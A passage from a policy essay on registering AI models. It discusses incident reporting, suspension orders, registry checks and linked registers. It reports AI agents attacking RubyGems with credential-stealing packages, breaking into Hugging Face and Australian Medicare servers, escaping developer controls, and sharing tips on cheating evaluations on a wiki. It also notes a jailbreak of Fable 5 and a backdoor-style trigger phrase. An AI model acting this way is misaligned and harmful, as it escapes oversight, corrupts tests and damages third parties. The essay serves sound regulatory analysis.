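- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- whether it involved internal use of a model;
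- a "short and plain" description.

The list doesn't include the model's name, version or hash. OpenAI could have called the model "an internal research model" and still met the law's requirements. Developers don't have to correct or extend a report later, and California's act doesn't let the office demand a technical investigation. Arnold and Llerena say that the state laws generally require little more than a date and a short summary.

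They also list questions that such a summary would leave open, several from the AI researcher Stephen Casper: what the models were told to do, what incentives they had, how their safeguards differed from those of the public versions, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. Most of these are about the system and the test conditions, so an official who knew only the developer, or even the exact weights, couldn't answer them.

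Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California too, as O'Melveny, another law firm, notes. Hugging Face could therefore have told the state before OpenAI did, but a report on 16 July could not have named the model or the developer.

### Attaching the duty to the developer

California may change its law. An executive order, N-9-26, directs a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like the one in July. LawAI has proposed a set of amendments, and one of them bears on the unit of registration. A frontier developer would have to report a qualifying incident whichever of its foundation models was involved, even if it used that model only in-house or hadn't finished training it.

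LawAI gives a good reason for this. As training gets more efficient, a duty that depends on each model's compute will cover less and less of what matters, while a duty on the developer won't shrink in this way. The developer also wouldn't have to calculate a model's compute during an emergency, when it would face disputes over synthetic data and abandoned runs.

The amendment would remove the doubt about the internal model in the July incident, because OpenAI would need only to have trained one model above the threshold, whether or not that model was involved. LawAI would also replace most of the harm requirements with events that a company can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. With both changes, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the incident. Changing the duty-holder alone would not have been enough, because the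 incident might still have fitted none of the four categories.

But a report under the amended duty could identify the model no better than one under the present law. Suppose Firm A reports in June that "an internal model" got into a supplier's server, and sends a similar report in September. Firm A fine-tunes its model every week, so there may be thirteen versions between the two. The reports would give officials a company and two dates, which isn't enough to tell whether the same weights caused both incidents, whether Firm A fixed the problem in between, or whether Reseller C is now serving a copy of the version involved in the June incident.

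LawAI proposes that the Office of Emergency Services be able to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with help from outside experts. This would be a big improvement on what happened in July. OpenAI brought in three researchers from two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but it set the terms of their review. According to Nolan, the review covered roughly the week around the break-in, and the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

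An investigation shouldn't be needed to learn something the developer could write on a form. The incident report should include the reference number that the developer always uses for that model, and a hash of the exact version involved. If the version changed during the incident, the report should give a hash for each period. It should also name the system or describe the test setup, and state which safeguards were off. This would take Firm A perhaps an hour once it knew what had happened, and it could send the details later if the first report is urgent.

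LawAI would also require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. The law should specify that this evidence includes the model's weights. OpenAI quarantined its internal model, but a company worried about another escape might delete its model instead, and nobody could then check the official account of the model's behaviour.

Even with better forms, the amendment applies only to frontier developers, so a company whose models all fall below 10^26 operations would have nothing to report, however capable they were. It also leaves a gap when another company modifies a model. If Reseller B fine-tunes Firm A's weights and the resulting model attacks somebody, Reseller B isn't a frontier developer, and Firm A may not know about the attack. It also isn't clear that Reseller B's version is still one of Firm A's models.

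### RubyGems, a wiki and a health portal

The Hugging Face incident is the best documented of several in 2026, partly because OpenAI disclosed it within two days of its own alert. Three others took longer to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI's role became public | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | 12 September | None |
| German wiki | About two months, including part of June | Early September | Yes, date not disclosed |
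| Australian health portal | 18 June | Late September | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Yes |

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its maintainers had to suspend new account registrations in May because somebody was flooding it with packages. LawAI puts the number of packages in the hundreds, while *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at 2,000. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI says that the agents' tasks were benign. That may well be true of what it asked them to do, but the attempted credential theft was still an incident.

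Nobody publicly connected the attack to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes how three outside researchers then did so from traces the agents had left. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, which is weak evidence by itself because anyone could have typed those letters. Willison was more impressed by how closely the behaviour matched that of agents on a German wiki, which OpenAI had already admitted were its own. No register now in force or proposed would have given the researchers much more than a list of companies to suspect.

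In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant site to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. Nolan reports that they made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such events. The European Commission says it received a report about the wiki but does not say when.

It received no formal report about RubyGems, a spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). LawAI thinks the uncertain scope of the duty may be part of the reason. The argument that works for Hugging Face would be harder to make here, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not yet on the market in May. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the model behind the RubyGems agents, so outsiders can't tell whether another released model was involved. An official deciding whether the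 law had required a report would first need the information that the report should have contained.

The Australian case shows how much tracing depends on detection. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and reached both public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

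Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the dates. The agent got into the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, about eight weeks later, when the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to review older training runs and tests. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before writing, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

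OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident for nearly two months of this delay. A deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part, and it gives a company some reason not to look hard for incidents. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. The deadline could have shortened the rest of the delay. If California's 15 days had applied from mid-August, OpenAI would have had to report by about the end of the month.

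But it would have reported to California, which may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. LawAI's amendments would add agencies in other states and confidential alerts to developers whose systems have the same weakness. Neither list includes a foreign government whose website an agent has broken into, so Australia might not have been notified any sooner.

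## Suspending, fining and recalling

Once officials have traced an incident to a model, they have to decide what to order and who must comply. Suppose tests show that Firm A's fine-tuned weights can write working attacks on hospital networks whenever a user gets past the chat assistant's filters. The authority could bar the weights, make Firm A change the assistant, shut down one of the services, or act against the company.

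### Orders and escape routes

| Order | Who must act | How soon it works | Harmless uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the fine-tuned weights | Firm A and Reseller B | Hours | Everything that runs on those weights |
| Change the assistant | Firm A, then its resellers | Days or weeks, if a new filter needs training | Requests that the new filter blocks by mistake |
| Stop Reseller C's service | Reseller C or its hosting company | Minutes | Everything Reseller C's customers do with it |
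| Exclude Firm A from the market | Firm A and everyone who buys from it | Weeks or months, if the law requires a hearing | All of Firm A's products |
| Fine Firm A | Firm A | Months | None directly |

The easiest way to escape an order that identifies its target only by trade name is to rename the product, which a company can do in an afternoon. Renaming doesn't defeat an order that gives a hash, but slight retraining does. Firm A's next weekly fine-tune won't match the barred file, and Reseller C's quantised copy never did. The authority could cover both by barring the named weights and everything derived from them. It might then have to prove that two files with different hashes are related, which gets harder the more somebody has retrained the second one.

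An order to change the assistant doesn't affect the coding agent, which runs on the same weights, so an attacker could switch products. If the authority stops Reseller C, its customers can move to Reseller B the same day. Reseller C could also reopen on servers abroad, and its users might notice only a new web address. Naming the hosting company in the register would help a little, because officials could tell that company not to take the service back.

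A company facing exclusion can move the activity to an affiliate. The order should therefore cover every company under common control, and the authority needs to know which companies those are. Excluding Firm A also wouldn't stop Resellers B and C, which have their own copies of the weights, unless the order covered them too.

The best target is usually the smallest thing that contains the fault. If Reseller C has removed a filter, stopping Reseller C is enough. If the weights are dangerous behind any filter Firm A can build, the authority has to bar the weights, even though this also ends a great many harmless uses.

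A *recall* requires people to give up or delete copies they already have. Carmakers can write to the owners of a faulty car because vehicle registers list them. A register of weights would not list who holds copies. A register of deployments comes closest, since it would name the commercial hosts, but it would miss people who had downloaded the weights for their own use.

### Making buyers check

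The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would enforce registration through the market. It would become illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services, whether the user was a company, an individual or a government. In her 2026 version, Hadfield puts the duty to check on commercial buyers. McKernon and colleagues add some of the practical details. Combined, the design would work like this:

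1. The developer registers its model, and the registry gives the model a unique identifier and a digital certificate.
2. The registry lists the identifier in a public database, while the rest of the filing stays confidential.
3. A business looks up the model before buying access to it, and perhaps again every time its software calls the model.
4. If officials find a serious risk, they suspend the entry. The next check fails, and the business has to stop using the model or face a penalty.

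Employers in the US have to check that new employees are allowed to work there, and banks have to verify their customers' identities. In both cases the government has thousands of private companies do checks it couldn't afford to do itself. This method also works on foreign developers, because a developer with no office in the country still has to register if it wants to sell to businesses there.

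Suspension could be very fast. In Hadfield's example, a developer discloses a dangerous capability that its rivals haven't yet looked for in their own models. Officials could suspend the rivals' entries until the rivals had tested for it. But buyers would learn of the suspension only when they checked the register. A company that looked up Firm A's model only when it signed the contract might go on using the model for a year after the suspension.

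The identifier has to match whatever officials want to switch off. Suspending an identifier that covers a whole model family also cuts off its small, harmless members, but if every version has its own identifier, Firm A's customers need a new one each week. A service that switches models, as Fable 5 does, would have to send the identifier of the model that answered. The buyer still has to trust the seller that the identifier is correct, unless attested hardware links it to the weights on the server.

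A buyer who can't find a model in the register also needs to know whether it is illegal or just below the size threshold for registration. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to large customers that their models are registered or exempt. A signed declaration of exemption would be more useful than a promise in a contract, because software could check it in the same way as a certificate.

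A check at every call would add some delay. If each one took 50 milliseconds, a chat user wouldn't notice, but an agent that made 400 calls in a row would finish 20 seconds later. The registry would also have to handle about 8,600 checks a second on average for the 746 million daily calls to Beijing's main AI companies. Its logs would record which companies used which models and when.

Dependence on the registry is a bigger problem. If it went offline, buyers would have to either stop using AI or carry on without checking. If they had to stop, a fault in a government computer could disrupt banks and hospitals across the country. If they were allowed to carry on, anyone who wanted to keep a suspended model running could do so by attacking the registry.

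A certificate that expires after an hour would avoid most of this. The seller would fetch a new one every hour and send it with the model's answers. The registry would handle 24 requests a day for each model from each seller and learn nothing about individual calls. Short outages would usually do no harm, and a suspension would take at most an hour to reach everyone. This seems clearly better than contacting the registry on every call.

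None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded. A model on someone's own computer doesn't need a seller's server, and the user can delete any check in the software that runs it. If the duty covered internal use, a hospital would probably obey it and stop using a suspended model anyway. McKernon and colleagues expect the design to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered model would waste public money. Suspending an open model could therefore stop careful companies from using it while the people officials are most worried about carry on.

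### What the fines amount to

Fines are the only sanctions in New York's section 1428. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the register's costs, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A company with $500 million in revenue that didn't file for a year would be fined $365,000, or about 0.07% of its revenue.

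The attorney general can seek more through a civil action, with penalties that EconoTimes puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to developers that fail to submit required reports, or that make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well they follow their own safety frameworks. Four violations could cost up to $10 million, which is 0.1% of Firm A's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year. Firm A would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

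McKernon and colleagues prefer fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, though they also allow for a fixed daily fine. They don't recommend a particular percentage, but they give examples from other industries. Ireland's 2023 data protection fine on Meta was €1.2 billion, or around 2% of turnover, and Pfizer's 2009 fine for promoting drugs for unapproved uses was 4.6%. A 2% fine would cost Firm A $200 million, but Lab D, the invented company with no revenue, would pay nothing. A law could solve this by charging the percentage or a substantial daily amount, whichever is higher.

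Suspension can cost more than any of New York's fines. If the suspended model brings in half of Firm A's revenue, a two-week suspension would cost the company about $190 million, and its customers would lose money too. Removing a model from the register for an inadequate filing, as the 2023 proposal would, therefore seems too harsh. A missing field doesn't make a model more dangerous, and thousands of businesses would lose a tool because of the developer's filing. Fines are a better penalty for bad filings, but they are a poor way to deal with a dangerous model because the company can keep it running while the case goes on.

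### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to a foreign person anywhere, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

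Americans also lost access, although the order didn't bar them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is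 right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could use another model.

Four members of the House of Representatives raised this point with Lutnick on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, including open-weight models still in public use. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide. A law that lets officials suspend a model should specify both in advance.

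The government lifted the order in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards and both products run on the same underlying model. This sequence is understandable because the government could name everyone who would use Mythos, whereas Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

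To remedy the problem with Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The company says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell what standard the old ones had failed to meet. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Access returned the next day.

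The order named models, the first exemption depended on a list of customers, and the fix changed one system. Anthropic doesn't mention any change to the weights, so a register of weights might have shown the same entry before and after the dispute, while a register of systems would have shown the new classifier.

Controlling only the weights wouldn't have achieved what the government wanted. Rozenshtein points out that when people use a hosted model, the weights never leave the developer's servers. A ban on exporting the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some needed to fix the problem, but not ordinary users abroad. The government instead treated access to the running model as an export.

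It isn't clear that the law lets the Commerce Department use export controls to suspend a hosted model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and companies had relied on three of its published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of software isn't an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, so it is hard to argue that the developer has released the model's technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued. A government that wants to suspend hosted models would have a clearer legal basis with a statute written for that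 purpose.

Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department does this fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular buyers, but had never done anything as broad as the Anthropic directive. Other agencies didn't review the order first, and a senior official told Congress that they didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. A statute could let the department act just as quickly but require written reasons within, say, three days.

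Anthropic complied, so nobody tested how easy the order was to evade. The letter used product names, so a less cooperative company might have put the same weights into a product with a new name and argued that the letter didn't cover it. Customers could also have kept using a suspended model without realising it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any of their suppliers could still route requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An identifier attached to every answer would have made this check much easier.

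### When the customer's identity decides

Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which customers the order covered. In a case reported in July, by contrast, the sellers knew who their customers were, but the rules didn't apply to them. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, OpenAI and Google confirmed they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it links to the Chinese military.

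The sales are legal. The list restricts what the Pentagon can buy, and export controls apply to named companies and places. Singapore isn't a restricted place, and a subsidiary there is a separate company from its parent.

Each AI company therefore applies its own test. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere if it can enforce its safeguards. It told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids customers to use its models' answers to train rival models. According to RTÉ, Anthropic refuses to serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms in places it doesn't support, such as China and Russia. The same subsidiary could be accepted by two of these companies and refused by the third.

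The US government has an ownership rule too, but it isn't in force. The Affiliates Rule would automatically extend restrictions on firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List to any company that those firms, alone or together, own at least 50% of (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The government suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Even after the suspension ends, the rule wouldn't automatically cover a subsidiary of a company on the Pentagon's list, because that list isn't the same as the Entity List.

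Small differences in wording change which companies a rule covers. If a listed Chinese firm and a Singaporean investor each owned exactly half of a joint venture, the government's rule would cover it and Anthropic's wouldn't. If the Chinese firm then sold 1% of the venture to the investor, neither rule would cover it. A test of who actually controls the company would be harder to evade but would take a seller much longer to apply.

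The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares this to the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export controls. The Israeli company QuaDream used a subsidiary to reach the European market. The Atlantic Council wants AI resellers and large customers to disclose their beneficial owners, and would make the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors the unit of regulation. That would deal with a customer like Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which signs contracts under its own name, but it would do less about fake accounts. Anthropic has told Congress that it believes Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude.

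None of the four registers would include this information, because they record who makes or runs a model, not who buys access to it. Hadfield's check wouldn't help either, because it has the buyer verify the model, while here the seller has to verify the buyer, as a bank does. The government could require sellers to keep ownership records for their large business customers and produce them on request, which would avoid a central list of everyone who uses AI. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the newest US restriction on Chinese companies' remote access, from November, as aimed at the use of AI chips in South-East Asian data centres. The restriction may therefore make little difference to a subsidiary that only buys access to an American model.

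## Linking several registers together

A government could keep short registers of companies, weights, systems and deployments instead of choosing a single unit. It could give every entry a permanent number and require each entry to list the numbers of the entries it depends on. An official who started with a deployment could then follow the numbers to its weights and to the companies behind it. Aviation and financial regulators already link records in this way, and both have found it hard to keep the links accurate.

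### Aircraft: design, machine and airline

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, registers each aircraft under its own number, and certifies the airline that flies it. Two links connect these records. According to *Identification data* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, each aircraft has a plate with its builder, model, serial number and any type certificate number, which identifies the approved design. The airline's operations specifications, which set out what it may do, list the type, registration mark and serial number of every aircraft it uses. Under the eCFR's *Contents of operations specifications*, the airline may not fly an aircraft that isn't on the list.

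An investigator at a crash site can therefore trace the wreck to its design, owner and airline. Officials can also start with a design and find the aircraft and their owners, as they did after a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing 737-9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The next day, the FAA sent an emergency order to all known US owners and operators, barring the affected aircraft from flying until they had been inspected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) estimates that the order covered 144 aircraft on the US register.

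But the order didn't apply to the 737-900ER, another model with an identical door plug. The FAA later recommended checks on that model after some airlines had found problems with the bolts, according to ch-aviation's *FAA recommends B737-900ER door plug checks*. An AI register would have the same trouble if two unrelated models shared a filter or a flawed training dataset.

The links also depend on owners keeping their details up to date. Owners have long had to report a sale, a scrapped aircraft or a new address, but about a third of the register's 357,000 records were inaccurate by 2010, according to the FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010). The FAA had been sending owners a form every three years, but many never replied and some letters came back undelivered, so it decided that registrations should expire.

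| Rule | Projected share of inaccurate records | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system, no expiry | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every 7 years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every 5 years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every 3 years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

The FAA chose a three-year renewal period for aircraft registrations. Renewal makes owners reply, but doesn't ensure that their information is accurate. A government audit reported in AIN's *DOT IG* (2013) found that the FAA didn't check the new registrations against the original records, and that about 5,600 aircraft had incomplete registration records. The FAA (2022) later lengthened the period to seven years, though owners must refile sooner if the agency finds that their information is inaccurate.

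### Derivatives: company, product and trade

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted to know who owed what to whom. They now use three identifiers, which the industry's trade association describes (ISDA, 2014). The legal entity identifier (LEI) identifies a company, the unique product identifier (UPI) a type of contract, and the unique transaction identifier (UTI) a single trade.

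Officials can use the legal entity identifier (LEI) to add up a bank's exposures, and the unique product identifier (UPI) to find everyone who has traded a type of contract that has become risky. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, explains that the unique transaction identifier (UTI) lets officials follow a trade through every later change.

Products can also have a more detailed identifier, the OTC ISIN. Its data include everything in the UPI's, according to *Streamlining post-2008-crisis financial reporting* by DSB, which issues both identifiers. An AI register could similarly use a short number for a model family and a longer one for the exact weights.

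The product and transaction identifiers took years to establish. A 2014 study recommended creating them, according to FSB's *Governance arrangements for the UPI* (2019). DSB (2024) dates the technical guidance to 2017, the international standards to 2020 and 2021, and the first announcements of mandatory product identifiers to 2022. The ROC, a committee of more than 65 authorities from over 50 countries, oversees the identifiers.

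In the EU, both parties to a trade must report it by the next business day, and data centres called trade repositories try to match the two reports. The repositories receive 53 million new or updated records a day, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. When new reporting rules began in 2024, about 20% of reports failed the repositories' checks, but this fell to between 1% and 2.5% by February 2025, according to ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025).

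Matching took longer to improve. In mid-2024, around 30% of reports had no matching report from the other party, and 10–12% still had none at the end of 2025. A common file format helped, and so did following up with companies. ESMA had national authorities contact 86 companies about 228 reporting problems, and a year later the number of misreported contracts had at least halved in 149 of those cases. If the two parties are in different countries, officials may have to question both, because they can't tell in advance whose report is wrong.

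ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) estimates that companies spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on the EU's three main transaction-reporting regimes, one of which covers derivatives. It attributes the cost mainly to overlapping rules, frequent changes and two-sided reporting, not to the volume of data. This suggests that frequent filings to an AI register would be affordable as long as software makes them and only one company reports each fact.

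### A small linked register for AI

A minimal version needs four tables, shown here for Firm A and its two resellers with invented hashes and dates. The company table also needs each company's emergency contact and any parent company, and the deployment table also needs server locations and user numbers.

Companies:

| Company | Name |
|---|---|
| C1 | Firm A |
| C2 | Reseller B |
| C3 | Reseller C |

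Weights:

| Weights | Description | Developer | Made from | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Base weights | C1 | None | 7c1e |
| W2 | Fine-tuned version | C1 | W1 | a04b |
| W3 | Quantised copy | C1 | W2 | 59d2 |

Systems:

| System | Description | Built by | Tools | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sys1 | Chat assistant | C1 | Web search | Hacking, biology, self-harm |
| Sys2 | Coding agent | C1 | Runs code, edits files | Hacking |

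Deployments:

| Deployment | Description | Operator | System | Weights | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Public assistant | C1 | Sys1 | W2 | 10 January | Now |
| D2 | Public coding agent | C1 | Sys2 | W2 | 10 January | Now |
| D3 | Internal coding agent | C1 | Sys2 | W2 | 4 January | Now |
| D4 | Assistant at Reseller B | C2 | Sys1 | W2 | 1 February | Now |
| D5 | Assistant at Reseller C | C3 | Sys1 | W2 | 1 February | 2 March |
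| D5 | Assistant at Reseller C | C3 | Sys1 | W3 | 3 March | Now |

Reseller C has two rows because it switched to the quantised copy on 3 March. A service that sends some requests to a second model would have two rows with overlapping dates.

Suppose researchers find that the fine-tuned weights, W2, write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. An official searches the weights table for anything made from W2 and finds W3, then searches the deployments table for W2 and W3 and finds that all five deployments are affected. Without the "made from" column, the official would have missed Reseller C, which no longer runs W2 itself.

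To find out which company is responsible for D4, the official looks up its operator and finds Reseller B, which can stop the service. The system and weights entries both lead to Firm A, which can repair the filters or retrain the model. The law must still specify which company is liable for what.

The official handling the complaint about Reseller C's answer on 2 March picks the D5 row that covers that date. That row lists W2 and Sys1, so the official knows which file to ask for and which tools and filters to test it with.

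| Table removed | Which deployments use the faulty weights? | Who answers for D4? | What was D5 running on 2 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Found, but with nobody to contact | Fails | Found |
| Weights | D5 is missed | Reseller B found, developer of the weights not | "W2", with no hash to check a file against |
| Systems | Found | Reseller B found, builder of the assistant not | Weights found, tools and filters not |
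| Deployments | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The deployments table matters most because it links the other three. New York's register is roughly the companies table alone, so it can't be used to answer any of these questions. China's two-level filing comes closer, but it still can't be used to answer the question about 2 March.

### What Firm A would file in a year

The burden depends on how often things change, and there are no good public figures for that, so this estimate rests on assumptions:

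- Firm A fine-tunes its model every week and makes a new quantised copy every quarter, which gives 56 new sets of weights.
- It edits each system's prompt twice a week and its filters once a month, which gives 232 new system versions, as in the earlier example.
- It puts each weekly fine-tune, and each edit to a system, into its own three deployments on different days. That takes 156 filings for the weights and 348 for the edits.
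- It moves each of those deployments to different servers four times a year.
- It files its company details once and changes a contact once.

The resellers would file for their own deployments. The table compares filing everything at once with a lighter rule, under which Firm A keeps most of this information in a log that officials can open on request. Firm A would file only weights that pass the 20% test for model families (assumed to happen twice), four important changes to each system, new servers and company details. It would also confirm its entries twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues propose.

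| Subject of the filing | Everything filed at once | Log plus major changes |
|---|---|---|
| Company details | 2 | 2 |
| Weights | 56 | 2 |
| Systems | 232 | 8 |
| New weights or settings in a deployment | 504 | 0 |
| New servers | 12 | 12 |
| Twice-yearly confirmation | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 806 | 26 |

If an employee spent half an hour on each filing, the full version would take 403 hours a year and the lighter one 13. At $100 an hour, that is about $40,000 and $1,300. A company with revenue above $500 million can afford either, and software could make most of the filings, so cost is a weak argument against filing everything, at least for Firm A. Cost is a stronger objection for a reseller with ten employees, but EU derivatives rules suggest a solution. They let a party to a trade have someone else report for it while remaining legally responsible, and Reseller C could have Firm A file on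 the same terms.

A stronger argument for logs is that a central store of every prompt and filter setting would be very useful to attackers, while officials would rarely look at most of it. Aviation has a precedent for leaving such details with the company. If the FAA approves the format, an airline can maintain its own current list of aircraft, and its operations specifications refer to that list.

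Logs have two weaknesses, and the first is that a company could rewrite its log after an incident. To prevent this, software can chain the entries together with hashes:

hash of today's entry = H(today's entry + hash of the previous entry)

Here H is the hash function. If Firm A's software sends the latest hash to the registrar every day, Firm A can't later alter the entry for 2 March without changing every later hash, which would then no longer match the registrar's copies. This adds 365 tiny automatic filings a year. The filings don't expose an entry that was false from the start or an edit that bypassed the logging software. An employee making a change like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025 might bypass the software this way.

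The other weakness is that officials must know whose log to open. If the weights are faulty and a thousand companies run them, asking every company in the country what it uses would take far too long. The two-level identifiers proposed for derivatives would help, with the register listing each deployment's model family and the operator's log recording the exact weights. Officials could find every deployment in the family, then require the operators to check their logs within, say, 24 hours. This seems better than either alternative, since officials would quickly get a list of whom to call without collecting 806 filings a year from one company.

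### Where the links break

Suppose Firm A publishes W2 for anyone to download, and a small company fine-tunes it and sells the result as its own model. The new file has a different hash, so if the company doesn't register it, the weights table won't link it to W2. A search for deployments of the faulty weights will then miss the company's model, and officials won't be able to tell from the results that they are incomplete. Officials could require large hosting services to ask customers which model they started from, but that would still miss anyone running the model on their own computers.

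An independent host that does register may later switch models or close down without updating its entry. The aviation figures suggest that a duty to report such changes won't be enough, so the entry should expire unless the host renews it. Six months seems a reasonable period, since hosts probably change models much more often than aircraft change owners. But a missed renewal could shut down a service that a hospital relies on. Airlines, lenders and others raised a similar objection in 2008, when the FAA proposed its renewal rule. The final rule therefore provided for two reminders instead of one, with the first sent 180 days before the registration expires.

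Linking registers is harder across borders. In aviation, the country where an aircraft is registered relies largely on safety oversight by the country responsible for its design, according to *What are the basic considerations for this policy?* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. A foreign airline's US operations specifications also cite the operator certificate issued by its home country, according to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. AI has no such arrangement, so if Reseller C moved its service abroad, its D5 entry would end and the new country would have no reason to cite the old number.

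Some identifiers would be easy to link across registers. Many companies already have a legal entity identifier (LEI), which works across borders and could serve as the company number. A hash of the weights is the same in every country, provided registrars agree on the hash function and the order of the files. Deployment numbers are harder to link, because governments would have to exchange them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states share confidential frontier AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The same platform could presumably carry deployment numbers.

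### Where aircraft and trades are poor guides

An aircraft is in one place at a time, has its number painted on the outside and can't be copied. When the FAA grounded 144 aircraft in January 2024, anyone at an airport could have seen whether one of them took off. Faulty model weights could be copied to a thousand more servers within a day, and nobody could tell from a chat window whether they were in use.

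Aviation regulators also approve a design before they register aircraft built to it, but entry W2 would show only that Firm A had filed information. Buyers who check the register before using a model might mistake its registration number for a safety certificate, so the registry should state on every entry that nobody has approved the model.

Trades differ from AI services because both parties to a trade know its terms and have money at stake. Each trade should have two reports, so ESMA can count the unmatched ones. Reseller C's customers have their chat logs but don't know which weights produced the answers. Firm A knows which files it delivered to Reseller C, but not which of them Reseller C loaded on 2 March. Unless the servers have attested hardware, there is no second report to compare with Reseller C's.

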